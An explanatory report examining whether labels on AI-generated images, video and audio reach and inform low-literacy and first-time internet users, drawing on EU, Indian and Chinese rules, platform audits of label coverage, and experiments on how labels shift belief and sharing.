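# Do AI-generated content labels work for low-literacy and first-time internet users?

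## What is an AI label meant to tell people, and who might miss the message?

An AI label is a visible or spoken notice that AI made or altered an image, a video or a sound. People need these notices because AI-made pictures and recordings can look and sound real. The European Union and California have passed laws that call for them, and Meta, Google and TikTok have started to attach them to posts. But many internet users read little or have owned a phone for only a few weeks, and they may miss a notice that is often just a few words or a small symbol on a crowded screen.

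Suppose a woman who recognises only a handful of written words bought her first smartphone last month. A cousin sends her a video in which a government minister announces the end of a food ration. The minister never said this. Someone made the video with a video generator, so it is a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered content that would falsely appear authentic. The letters "AI" appear in small type in one corner. An auditor would record that the video carries a label, but the woman may not have learned anything from it.

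### Marks for people and marks for software

The popular press often uses "digital watermarking" to mean any technical sign of AI origin, as Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues noted in *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023), a policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The term lumps together labels, watermarks and provenance metadata, which serve different purposes.

A label is a notice meant for people, such as letters in the corner of an image, a line of text under a post, or a spoken announcement at the start of a recording. A watermark is a mark in the pixels or sound of the content itself. Some watermarks are visible, and letters burned into a video frame are both a watermark and a label. Others are too faint for people to perceive, and only detection software can find them. Provenance metadata is machine-readable information attached to a file that records its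 origin and edits. The main standard is C2PA Content Credentials, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It works like a chain of custody for evidence, using cryptographically signed statements about the file's origin that software can produce when it creates the file.

European policy follows roughly the same division. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes an EU code that encourages metadata on the AI system, its provider, the time of generation and the type of manipulation. For viewers, the code's drafters proposed icons, labels or disclaimers, perhaps with one common EU icon and a second layer of detail about what was changed. If that second layer sits behind the icon, viewers have to know that the icon opens and then read what appears.

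Faint watermarks and metadata don't help the woman with the forwarded clip unless an app detects them and puts a notice on her screen. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) warn in *Understanding AI transparency* that image and video editors may alter or remove metadata when they process a file. So a clip can leave the generator with a complete technical record and reach her phone with no visible label. Text burned into the picture remains after the metadata is gone, unless someone crops it out.

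### "Made by AI" does not mean "false"

Labels also differ in purpose. A process label describes how the content was made, not whether it is true, while a harm label warns that the content may mislead or injure. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in an experiment in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. One notice described an image as "generated using artificial intelligence", another warned that it "could mislead people", and a hybrid combined the two.

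Labels for AI-made content and labels for misleading content apply to sets of content that only partly overlap. The 2023 brief by Wittenberg and colleagues gives several examples. A computer-generated video of an event that never happened is both AI-made and misleading, while a family photograph from which an algorithm has removed strangers in the background is AI-altered but harmless. A person can also mislead without AI, by splicing real footage with ordinary editing software or putting a false caption under a genuine photograph. David Rand, a co-author of the brief, told MIT Sloan that "a lot of misleading content is not AI-generated" and that a lot of AI content is not misleading.

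The letters on the minister's video are a process label, which means only that AI had a part in making the clip. The woman cannot conclude from them that the minister never spoke or that the content is dangerous. A ministry could use the same generator to put a true announcement into her own language, and that clip would carry the same two letters. If she has picked up the idea that "AI" means "fake", she will disbelieve the true clip as well as the false one.

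A harm label warning that the clip may mislead would be closer to what she needs, but someone has to judge the clip first. Wittenberg and colleagues give three reasons for preferring process labels. Openness about where content comes from may be valuable in itself, whatever its effects. Platforms may find it easier, and less contentious, to establish how someone made a video than whether its message is true. And people who distrust fact-checkers may accept a neutral statement about production more readily than a verdict on accuracy.

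People may not read the label as neutral, though. In the group's surveys in five countries, participants said that either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had happened. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* warns in its abstract that a label may blur the distinction between the authenticity of a picture and the truth of the claim it accompanies, and lower belief in true information. Process labels can also mislead people about how something was made. According to Helberger and colleagues, people who see a generic "AI-generated" notice often assume that AI produced the whole thing, when a person may have made it and used AI only for light editing.

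### Reading, digital skill and being new

The woman in the example has three difficulties that are easy to confuse. Low literacy means difficulty reading and using short everyday texts, in any language. Low digital literacy means little skill or experience with devices, apps and online conventions, however well a person reads. A first-time internet user has recently come online, usually on a phone and without having used a computer before.

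People may miss an AI label's message because they cannot read it or because they don't know how apps use labels. A retired graduate with her first smartphone can easily read "AI-generated", but she may not know whether the app, the sender or the video's maker put the label there, or that tapping it opens an explanation. A young man who cannot read but has watched and forwarded short videos for five years knows where apps put their badges and what happens when he taps one. He cannot read the letters "AI", though he could perhaps learn to recognize their shape, as he has with other badges. Plainer wording might help some people who read poorly, but it would do little for him. Explaining how badges work would help the graduate, but he already knows.

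The size of each group depends heavily on where the threshold for literacy is set. UNESCO's statisticians set it low, counting people as literate if they can read, write and understand a short, simple sentence about daily life (Montoya, *SDG 4.6.2*). *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a notice from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs for International Literacy Day, reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024. Two-thirds of them were women, and most lived in sub-Saharan Africa or in Central and Southern Asia. UNDP's *The words that change lives* still used the same total in September 2026.

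A person can meet that standard and still struggle with a notice on a screen. In *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries*, Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager (2026) put the number of functionally illiterate adults in the United States at 57 million, or 28 per cent of adults, up from 18 per cent just over a decade earlier. Most of them can read to some extent but have trouble with forms, complicated scheduling messages and the directions on prescription medicine. The figure of 739 million therefore leaves out many people who might struggle to read an AI label. It also overstates how many people with low literacy encounter these labels, because it includes people who never go online.

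Digital skill is harder to measure. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, relies on surveys of what people have recently done because it considers self-ratings of ability too subjective. In ITU's *Internet users' digital skills uneven* (2025), a person has basic digital skills if, in the last three months, they did at least one activity in each of five areas: communication and collaboration, problem solving, safety, content creation, and information and data literacy. Only eight countries had reported overall levels, and the share of their internet users with basic skills ranged from 16 to 74 per cent.

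Communication was the exception among the five skill areas, with at least three-quarters of internet users having basic skills in every country that reported on it. A person can therefore be able to receive and share a video but lack the skills that would help them judge it. The measure is limited because having done something once in three months is weak evidence of doing it well, and none of the five areas tests whether a person can interpret a label.

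There is only a rough proxy for the number of first-time internet users. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, up from a revised 6.1 billion in 2025. The increase of about 200 million is a net change between two rounded estimates, so it leaves out newcomers who replaced people who died or stopped using the internet. It also doesn't distinguish adults with their first phone from children who grew up watching videos on a parent's phone.

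Another 2 billion people remain offline, and the same figures suggest who will come online next. Internet use is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones, and 82 per cent in cities and 63 per cent in rural areas. In low-income countries, 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone, so many people there evidently have a phone but do not yet use the internet. Given where UNESCO's non-readers live, future newcomers are probably more likely than present users to have trouble reading, although neither agency's total shows how many people are both offline and unable to read.

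### From the screen to a decision

The psychologist Michael Wogalter developed the Communication-Human Information Processing model, or C-HIP, a widely used account of why people ignore accurate safety warnings. *Preface to the Special Issue*, Mayhorn and Wogalter's 2010 introduction to a set of studies on warnings, describes how a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The receiver then has to switch attention to the warning, keep attention on it, understand and remember it, reconcile it with existing beliefs and attitudes, and feel motivated enough to act. Processing can stop at any stage. Computer scientists have borrowed the model, and a blog post in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reduces it to whether a person sees a security warning, understands it, believes it and is motivated to act on it.

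For AI labels, it helps to add a first step, whether the label appears on the screen at all, because the other steps depend on it. That makes five steps, and "works" means something different at each one.

| Step | The label works at this step if | How it could fail with the minister's video |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The notice is on the screen, or in the sound, when the person meets the content | Someone crops the corner of the frame before forwarding the clip |
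| Noticed | The person sees or hears the notice and attends to it long enough to take it in | The woman watches the minister's face |
| Understood | The person can say correctly, in their own words, what the notice means | She takes "AI" for the logo of a television channel |
| Believed | The person accepts that the notice is true | She trusts her cousin more than a mark of unknown origin |
| Used | The person judges the content better, or acts more sensibly, because of the notice | She accepts that a computer made the clip and forwards it anyway, in case the ration really is ending |

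Success at one step is no evidence of success at the next, and losses accumulate. If a label got 80 per cent of people through each step, counting only those who had passed the one before, about 33 per cent would get through every step. The 80 per cent figure is invented, and it is too high for some steps. In advice to the drafters of the EU code, Miotto and Helberger cite research in which users failed to notice common warning labels, and other work in which small design changes altered what people took a warning to mean.

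At the last step, AI labels differ from the warnings that C-HIP was based on. The label on a pesticide drum has a correct response, such as putting on gloves, but a process label on a video does not. Some platforms might reasonably want it to inform viewers without changing what they share. A fall in belief is also a poor measure of success, since a viewer who rejects everything marked "AI" will reject true announcements too. A better standard is whether the viewer stops treating the footage as proof that the event happened and looks for other reasons to accept or reject the claim.

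The standard also has to cover false reassurance, the mistaken inference that unlabelled content is authentic or has been checked. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels on AI-made images lowered belief in the false claims beside them, but also made participants readier to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. A newcomer who has just learned what the letters mean might make that mistake more often than someone who has never noticed them. This is a guess, but if it is right, better comprehension would do some harm as well as good wherever many AI-made videos go unlabelled.

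In two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans, Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels reading "AI-generated" lowered people's belief in the claims made by misleading images but hardly changed their stated willingness to share the images. Accuracy is only one of the things people consider when they share something. They also share things because they are funny, alarming or relevant to a relative.

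C-HIP also includes the receiver's surroundings, including other people. The woman may watch the clip beside a nephew who reads well, and he may tell her what the letters mean, correctly or not. Mayhorn and Wogalter mention a laboratory method for studying warnings that people receive through someone else rather than from the manufacturer. Viewers who depend on others to read for them may usually learn what a written label says this way, and an experiment that tests each participant alone would miss it.

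## What labels do users see, and how often are they there?

The nephew can explain the letters "AI" to his aunt only if they are on the screen when the clip reaches her. Whether they are depends on who made the video, which app shows it and how it was shared. Laws in the EU, India and China now cover some of these steps, and researchers have begun to count how often the large platforms show a label.

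### The European rules

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems, must tell viewers or listeners when they have made a deepfake. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

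The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 set out how people must be told that content is AI-generated (European Commission, 2026). People must be able to perceive and understand the label without using special tools or doing anything to find it, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden marks. A label fails if people could easily miss it, for example because it sits under layers of menus. Each person must get the label no later than their first exposure to the content, so a label in the opening seconds of a video is not enough if viewers are likely to join partway through.

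A student in the EU who made the minister's video for fun and posted it would not have to label it under Article 50, because the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples of exempt activity include individuals making deepfakes and spreading them on social media. A campaign consultant who made the same clip for a client would have to label it.

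In both cases, the generator's provider would still have to add hidden marks, but the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve those marks and let people identify them. The Digital Services Act, a separate law, lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the steps the largest platforms may take to reduce risks to society.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in June 2026, sets out how the label should look. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Signatories that make deepfakes agree to show the capital letters "AI", either in a free EU icon or in an equivalent label of their own. They also agree to place the label where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner, and to keep it up long enough for people to notice. In a video, it should appear at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that clips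 and screenshots include it too. The code also encourages signatories to say whether AI generated the content or only modified it.

The letters are in English by default, even for audiences who use "IA" in French or "KI" in German. Signatories may switch to the national abbreviation where a language law rules out English. Sound-only deepfakes get a short, plain spoken disclaimer, either in the language of the recording or in English. For video, a spoken notice is optional, so a two-minute clip of the minister talking could satisfy the code with two letters in the corner and no spoken notice in the woman's own language that a computer made it.

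Both European texts address people with little digital skill. The Commission tells deployers to consider their foreseeable audience, not an average viewer, when deciding whether their content is a deepfake. If that audience includes children, older people or people with lower digital and AI literacy, content that would fool only them may still need a label. Under the code's design rules, signatories should also consider differences in digital literacy, language proficiency and general knowledge.

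The requirements for the label itself cover this point in less detail. The Commission says that children and people with disabilities must be able to understand a label for it to be clear, but it does not name adults who read poorly. Its detailed advice is about children, for whom notices should be as simple and short as possible, appear in the country's official language or languages, and perhaps use graphics or video. Most of this advice would also suit adults who read poorly.

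Neither the guidelines' passage on clear labels nor the code's design rules set a reading level. The Commission tested the EU icons with users in several countries, but the code does not require signatories to test their own labels with people who have low literacy. It does require labels to work with screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud. A screen reader could help someone who sees well but cannot read, if she knew her phone had one.

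### India and China

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended its IT Rules on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February. The rules require clear labels and permanent metadata on "synthetically generated information", Business Today (2026) reported, and they cover sound as well as images and video. According to DSCI's *IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026), a summary from an Indian data-security industry body, the labelling duty applies to online services that offer tools to create or spread such content. In the EU, the duty to show a label falls on the person or organisation that made the deepfake, and amateurs are exempt. A duty on the service could also cover amateurs' clips.

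The ministry's draft of October 2025 would have required a label to cover 10 per cent of the visual area. The final rules replaced that figure with a requirement that the label be prominent, according to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. This leaves more to each platform's judgement. On a full-screen video on an upright phone, a 10 per cent label would be a band across the full width and a tenth of the height, far larger than a corner badge. It would have been hard to miss and easy for an inspector to measure. The size alone would not have helped people who cannot read, but it would have left room for large letters, a second language or a drawing.

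In April 2026 the ministry proposed that labels stay on display continuously, but it had probably not adopted the proposal by late August. After a minister told parliament about the labelling rules on 6 August, IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported the duty as "clear labelling and traceable metadata", wording that does not mention continuous display. On 22 August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) quoted an official on a different proposal, which would oblige platforms to follow the ministry's advisories. The ministry might bring that proposal into force separately. Both reports are consistent with the continuous-display rule still being pending, but neither confirms it.

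China's labelling measures date from September 2025 and come with a technical standard that includes an audio signal. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) described China as the only country with nationwide rules that strictly require labels on AI-generated content of any kind in any public online space, though they collected their material before India's amendment. Unlike the EU's duty on deepfakes, China's rules apply without anyone first judging that a video would deceive people, so many harmless videos should carry labels too. The rules may not cover a video that one relative sends to another in a private message, since Gao and colleagues describe the duty as one for public spaces.

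### The wording on four platforms

Most people see AI labels inside an app, where the platform chooses their form. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Maastricht University and the University of St. Gallen, catalogued the labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. The table gives the main English wording recorded in the study and the share of labelled posts on which a viewer could see the label without opening the description.

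| Platform | On the post itself | Only in the description | Labels visible directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | "AI info"; "AI creator" for accounts that choose it | "Likely made with AI" | 60% |
| TikTok | "Creator labeled as AI-generated"; "Contains AI-generated media" | None | 100% |
| X | "Made with AI"; "Made with Grok Imagine" | None | 100% |
| YouTube | "AI" beside an information symbol | "Made with AI"; "Auto-dubbed" for synthetic speech | 82% |

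On Instagram, four in ten labelled posts had no label on the picture or video itself. Viewers had to open the description, which takes one or two taps, and read it. The label doesn't help newcomers who don't know that posts have descriptions. Under the Commission's standard, people should not have to do anything to find the notice, so a deployer who hid it this way would fall short. But the standard applies to deployers who make deepfakes, and hosting the video does not make a platform a deployer.

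Even the visible labels rely on some reading. Nearly all of them contain the letters "AI", whose shape the young man who cannot read might learn. An exception is "Made with Grok Imagine", which means something only to people who know that Grok is an AI system. Tapping a label also has different results on different platforms. YouTube may name the company whose technical signal led to the label, TikTok opens an explanation on phones but not on computers, and X's labels do not respond. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that platforms could all adopt the EU icons, which would give users one shape to learn.

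Platforms also have different labelling rules for people who post. Instagram requires them to label realistic AI video and sound but not still images. TikTok and YouTube require labels on realistic AI content more generally. X makes labelling optional, although it bans some kinds of manipulated media.

These four platforms are among the more active at labelling. Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI-generated content, but only 18 described labelling it. The study covered only platforms available in English, so it gives little idea of what happens on apps that serve a single region in its own languages.

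### How many deepfakes carry a label

To measure coverage, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms at the end of August 2026, using new accounts and the default recommendations. They used fifteen risk keywords, on subjects where deception could do public harm, such as "war", "police" and "politician", and five keywords about AI, such as "deepfake" and "madewithai". After removing duplicates and unsuitable posts, they had 10,722 posts. They drew 500 of these for close inspection, 125 from each platform (100 from the risk keywords and 25 from the AI keywords).

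Three of the researchers judged the 500 posts in two stages. They first searched each post for clear signs that someone had generated or manipulated it, pausing and checking accounts where necessary. They then asked whether a person with low digital literacy would believe the post was genuine after watching it once at normal speed, a viewpoint they chose because of the Commission's advice about diverse audiences. The researchers had to imagine this viewer's reaction, since no first-time internet users or people with low literacy took part. They were also estimating only whether such people would be fooled, not whether they would notice or understand a label.

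The team found 177 generated or manipulated posts, and 75 of them met its definition of a deepfake. Of these, 43 came from the risk keywords, and only 14 of the 43, or 33 per cent, carried a platform label. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 20 to 47 per cent, and the numbers for single platforms are too small to rank them. The 14 also appear to include posts labelled only in the description, so the share with a label in view may be lower. The deepfakes for which the team had view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

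Labels were much more common on the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through AI keywords. They suggest that people who write "AI" in a caption may also be more willing to use the platform's label, or less likely to remove the technical marks. If so, labels are most common where the creator isn't trying to fool anyone. Of the 43 deepfakes found through the risk keywords, only one had a creator who mentioned AI in the caption.

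Low coverage makes a missing label nearly useless as a sign of authenticity. Of the 400 posts from the risk keywords, 43 (11 per cent) were deepfakes. Across the full dataset, about 9 per cent of posts from those keywords carried an AI label. If the same rate held among the 400, about 364 had no label, and 29 of those (8 per cent) were deepfakes. A viewer who trusted only unlabelled posts would have been wrong about 8 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent if she had trusted every post.

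The researchers counted a post as AI-made only when they found clear signs, so they may have missed the best fakes. Five posts that they had not identified as generated or manipulated carried a platform's AI label. They also judged only the pictures, so a genuine video with a cloned voice would not count. All 20 keywords were in English or were names and hashtags in Latin letters, so we can't tell from this sample whether platforms label deepfakes in Hausa or Bengali at a different rate.

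### What platforms do with a marked file

Platforms find AI content mainly through the technical marks that generators leave in a file, so Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested whether platforms respond to these marks. On 21 September they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable marks. The researchers posted the files from an empty account without declaring them as AI, then checked for labels after 24 hours. YouTube received only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads in total. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61 per cent).

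Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, had run a similar test earlier in the year with content from Google, Meta and OpenAI models. The table shows its results, as Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise them, alongside those from September.

| Platform | September 2026 test | Indicator's earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | About a third |
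| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Not tested |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | About half |

The rise on Instagram is large, but the two teams used different sets of tools, and both tests were small. Six of Instagram's 14 labels and one of YouTube's five seem to have appeared only in the description. Without those, 29 of the 59 uploads, or 49 per cent, had a label that a viewer would see while scrolling.

All four platforms labelled everything made with Google's Gemini. TikTok labelled neither the image nor the video from OpenAI's tools, although both files carried Content Credentials, the standard that TikTok says it checks. Files from Kling AI, a Chinese generator, carried a visible watermark and AI metadata, but the platforms left six of seven Kling uploads unlabelled. The test conditions were nearly ideal for the platforms because every file came straight from the generator, whereas a person who wants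 to deceive can remove the watermark and metadata before posting.

In June 2025, AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, looked at top search results for ordinary hashtags. About half of the AI-generated posts on TikTok and fewer than a quarter of those on Instagram had a label, even counting AI hashtags in captions as labels. In August it examined TikTok accounts that post AI content automatically. Creators had labelled 30 per cent of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12 per cent, while TikTok had labelled 1 per cent.

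A year later, creators had added only about 40 per cent of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok, so automatic labelling has evidently grown. The share of YouTube posts with labels rose sharply among uploads from the third quarter of 2026, after the company introduced a new detection system in May. The September test took place during the EU's transition period for existing generators. That period has ended, so more files may now carry marks.

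These findings don't show how the share of deepfakes that are labelled has changed, because the earlier audits counted AI content in general and sampled it differently. The platforms' own reports don't show this either. Platforms must submit their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but the database has no filter for labelling decisions.

### What is left after someone forwards the clip

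The woman's cousin sent her the video, and many new users probably get videos the same way, through WhatsApp or a similar app. None of the audits described above tested a messaging app. The closest evidence comes from the last part of the September experiment, in which Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts from the platforms that allowed it and examined the files again.

Most of the original marks were gone, except for hidden signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, both in the metadata and as Content Credentials. YouTube did so for some files, and Instagram and X largely did not. EU guidance on elections recommends that platforms keep labels attached when people reshare content.

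Whether the woman sees a label therefore depends on how her cousin shares the video. If he sends a link and she opens it in TikTok, she sees any label TikTok shows. If he saves the video from Instagram and sends the file, she won't see a label such as "AI info", because the app displays it over the video and it isn't part of the picture. A screen recording could preserve the label, since it captures whatever is on the screen.

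A hidden watermark or TikTok's metadata might survive a messaging app's compression, but the app would still have to detect it. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so the company cannot inspect a video on its servers and would have to run the check on a phone.

A mark in the picture itself needs no such check, so the EU code's preference for icons embedded in the content and repeated through a video is useful in practice, although the code binds only signatories. In the sample of 500 posts from August, Rijsbosch and colleagues judged 141 to be AI-generated or 3D-rendered and found a visible AI mark within the picture in only 31 of them. In 14 of those 31, the only mark was the small Gemini symbol in the bottom right corner, which contains no words and means nothing to a viewer who doesn't already know the product.

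## Do AI labels change what people understand and believe?

A text label avoids the trouble with the Gemini symbol only if people understand the words correctly. In 2023, when platforms had barely begun to label AI content, Ziv Epstein, David Rand and two colleagues tested nine possible terms on more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. According to Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, each participant received one random term, such as "AI generated", "synthetic" or "deepfake", then read descriptions of 20 kinds of content and said whether the term applied to each.

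### Which words suggest AI, and which suggest deceit

Participants linked "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely with content made by AI. They linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had produced it. They didn't link "edited", "synthetic" or "not real" strongly with either kind. India's labelling rules refer to "synthetically generated information", so a platform that copied the legal phrase onto its label would be using a word that participants didn't particularly associate with AI.

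Some words changed meaning in translation. Chinese speakers took the word for "artificial" to imply that a person was involved, while English, Spanish and Portuguese speakers took it to imply automation.

According to Eastwood, the answers were similar whatever the participants' age, education, digital literacy or familiarity with AI. But this may not hold for people with low literacy, because all the participants, whatever their schooling, could read well enough to get through 20 written descriptions. The survey also used only four languages in five countries, evidently Chinese, English, Portuguese and Spanish, so the Indian participants must have answered in English, which most people in India cannot read.

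A person can know that a label has to do with AI and still be wrong about how much AI did. Altay and Gilardi (2024) studied this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. In their second experiment, about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain rated ten headlines, each shown with an image as in a Facebook post. One group saw no labels, and another saw labels on the AI-written headlines without any explanation. Three more groups first read different definitions of "AI-generated": AI had polished a journalist's text, written a first draft from the journalist's sources, or chosen the topic and written the whole article.

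The unexplained label lowered people's ratings by 0.10 points on a six-point scale, about the same as the label with the most extreme definition (0.08 points). The label had no detectable effect with either of the other definitions. People who saw the unexplained label had apparently assumed that AI did everything, but ChatGPT had written only a headline and a one-sentence introduction, working from the text of an existing article.

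Meta changed Instagram's first label, "Made with AI", to "AI info" after users complained that it falsely flagged their images (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). The new wording no longer overstates AI's role in a retouched photograph, but it leaves people to guess how large that role was. When Altay and Gilardi's participants had to guess, they overestimated AI's role.

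Later work also found that people use labels about how content was made to judge whether it is true. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how much each label had helped them, and reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. (By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) In their second experiment, participants rated the "generated using artificial intelligence" label 0.65 higher than the "could mislead people" label for explaining how the image was made. They also rated it 0.21 higher for showing whether the content was true or false, although the label describes only how the image was made. In the first experiment, however, participants rated a fact-checkers' "False" label slightly higher on truth than the AI label. On average, participants still found every label at least somewhat helpful for judging truth.

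### How far a label lowers belief

In both of these experiments, from late 2023, each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading, such as one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. Some saw the post alone, and others saw it with a label in a small banner under the image. After some unrelated tasks, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

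In the first experiment, the AI label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for a "Manipulated" label and 0.23 for "False". If belief follows a bell curve, a typical person who saw the AI label would be about as convinced as someone at the 44th percentile of the people who saw no label. In the second experiment, the hybrid of AI label and warning lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, equivalent to the 37th percentile. This combined effect was, if anything, a little less than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

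The AI label alone barely changed people's willingness to share and had no detectable effect on liking or commenting. In the first experiment, all the labels that did not mention AI reduced willingness to share. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a deepfake would therefore do better with a harm label, if it can establish that the clip is misleading.

Altay and Gilardi reached a similar conclusion about headlines. In their first experiment, with nearly 2,000 Americans, the AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points and a "False" label lowered them by 9.33. So people did not treat "AI-generated" as another way of saying "false". But the AI label lowered ratings about as much for true headlines as for false ones, and as much for headlines written by people as for those written by ChatGPT.

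Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a better sample than the other experiments. In mid-2024 they surveyed 3,861 people in Great Britain from a panel that a survey company had recruited through randomly chosen postal addresses. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it.

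The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It did not change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation. The authors suggest that interest depends on what people have just read, while support for a policy depends on more settled political views.

Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The researchers expected this to make the label more damaging, but the drop in perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among those who read the explanation. That implies a drop of roughly 0.24 points without it and 0.08 with it. The explanation made no such difference to the other three outcomes, so the finding needs repeating. Still, part of the distrust may have come from seeing an unfamiliar term. Of those who read the explanation, 53 per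 cent said they had heard no more than a small amount about generative AI recently, or were not sure.

These effects come from surveys that gave participants one post or article and a reason to look at it. Even so, some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants said they had missed the label at first glance. The effect may disappear on a crowded screen. *Human or AI*, a report by the Canadian think tank The Dais, describes an experiment with a mock Facebook feed in which full-screen AI labels made a meaningful difference to trust or sharing but small ones did not. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label designs and also found no effect on engagement.

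### People can believe the label and still be influenced

An AI label may inform people without making the content less persuasive. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports an experiment in which participants gave their views before and after reading short arguments for policies, such as making social media platforms liable for harmful posts. AI wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected any errors. Most participants who saw a label believed it, but the arguments persuaded them as much as they persuaded everyone else.

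This isn't necessarily a failure, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, and readers can reasonably judge it on its merits. But a fabricated video persuades by seeming to record something that happened. Once viewers know that the person in it never said those words, the video gives them no reason to think worse of that person.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) describe three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Participants watched a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or a moral transgression, and some first read a warning that the video was a deepfake. The video still influenced people who had read the warning.

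The warning in these experiments was much stronger than a platform's label, such as the letters "AI" in the corner of the minister's clip. It came before the video, so nobody could miss it by joining partway through, and it described that particular video as a deepfake. A viewer who reads, understands and believes the "AI" label might still feel that the minister is planning to cut the ration.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes a test with a deepfake of a witness who accuses another person of a crime. A warning about the deepfake was no more effective when viewers also received information that damaged the witness's credibility.

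### Do labels help people tell true from false?

Wittenberg and colleagues showed people only misleading images, so a fall in belief always counted as an improvement. Their experiments could not show whether labels improve people's judgement or just make them doubt anything labelled. Höltervennhoff and colleagues designed a survey to distinguish these effects, after running discussion groups on what people expected of labels.

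The five online discussion groups, held between December 2024 and February 2025, included 18 people: 12 from the EU and six from the United States. Some had never heard of AI labels, but many liked the idea, and several thought labels would especially help relatives with little media literacy. Half of the participants said they would see content more negatively if it carried a label.

Participants also doubted that platforms would apply labels fairly, and they worried that users would lie when asked to declare AI content. A few were surprised to learn that a platform might put an AI label on a genuine photograph. One group said that mislabelling a historical photograph in this way could lead people to question whether the Holocaust or the attacks of 11 September 2001 had happened.

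For the survey, in April 2025, the researchers recruited 1,354 people, half in the United States and half in the EU. Everyone judged the same 24 social media posts, which combined two kinds of picture with two kinds of claim:

- six AI-made pictures with true claims
- six AI-made pictures with false claims
- six human-made pictures with true claims
- six human-made pictures with false claims

A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" in the top right corner of every AI-made picture. For a third group, the labelling was wrong on a third of the posts. Some AI-made pictures had no label, and some human-made ones had one. For each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about the claim, such as whether a mob had stormed a hospital in Birmingham, and then rated their confidence.

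The researchers tested three predictions. Seeing labels might lead people to think harder about every post and so improve all their answers. It might lead them to think harder only about labeled posts, improving only those answers. Or people might use the label as a shortcut, taking "AI-generated" to mean "false" and no label to mean "true". The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the control group.

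| Picture | Claim | Belief in the claim when labels were in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | Fell | Better |
| AI-made | True | Fell | Worse |
| Human-made | False | Rose | Worse |
| Human-made | True | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The results fit the shortcut. Labels made people slightly better at spotting false claims with AI-made pictures. They rejected 84.9 per cent of these claims when the picture had a label, compared with 82.1 per cent when it did not. But with labels, people also rejected more true claims that came with AI-made pictures and accepted more false claims that came with human-made ones.

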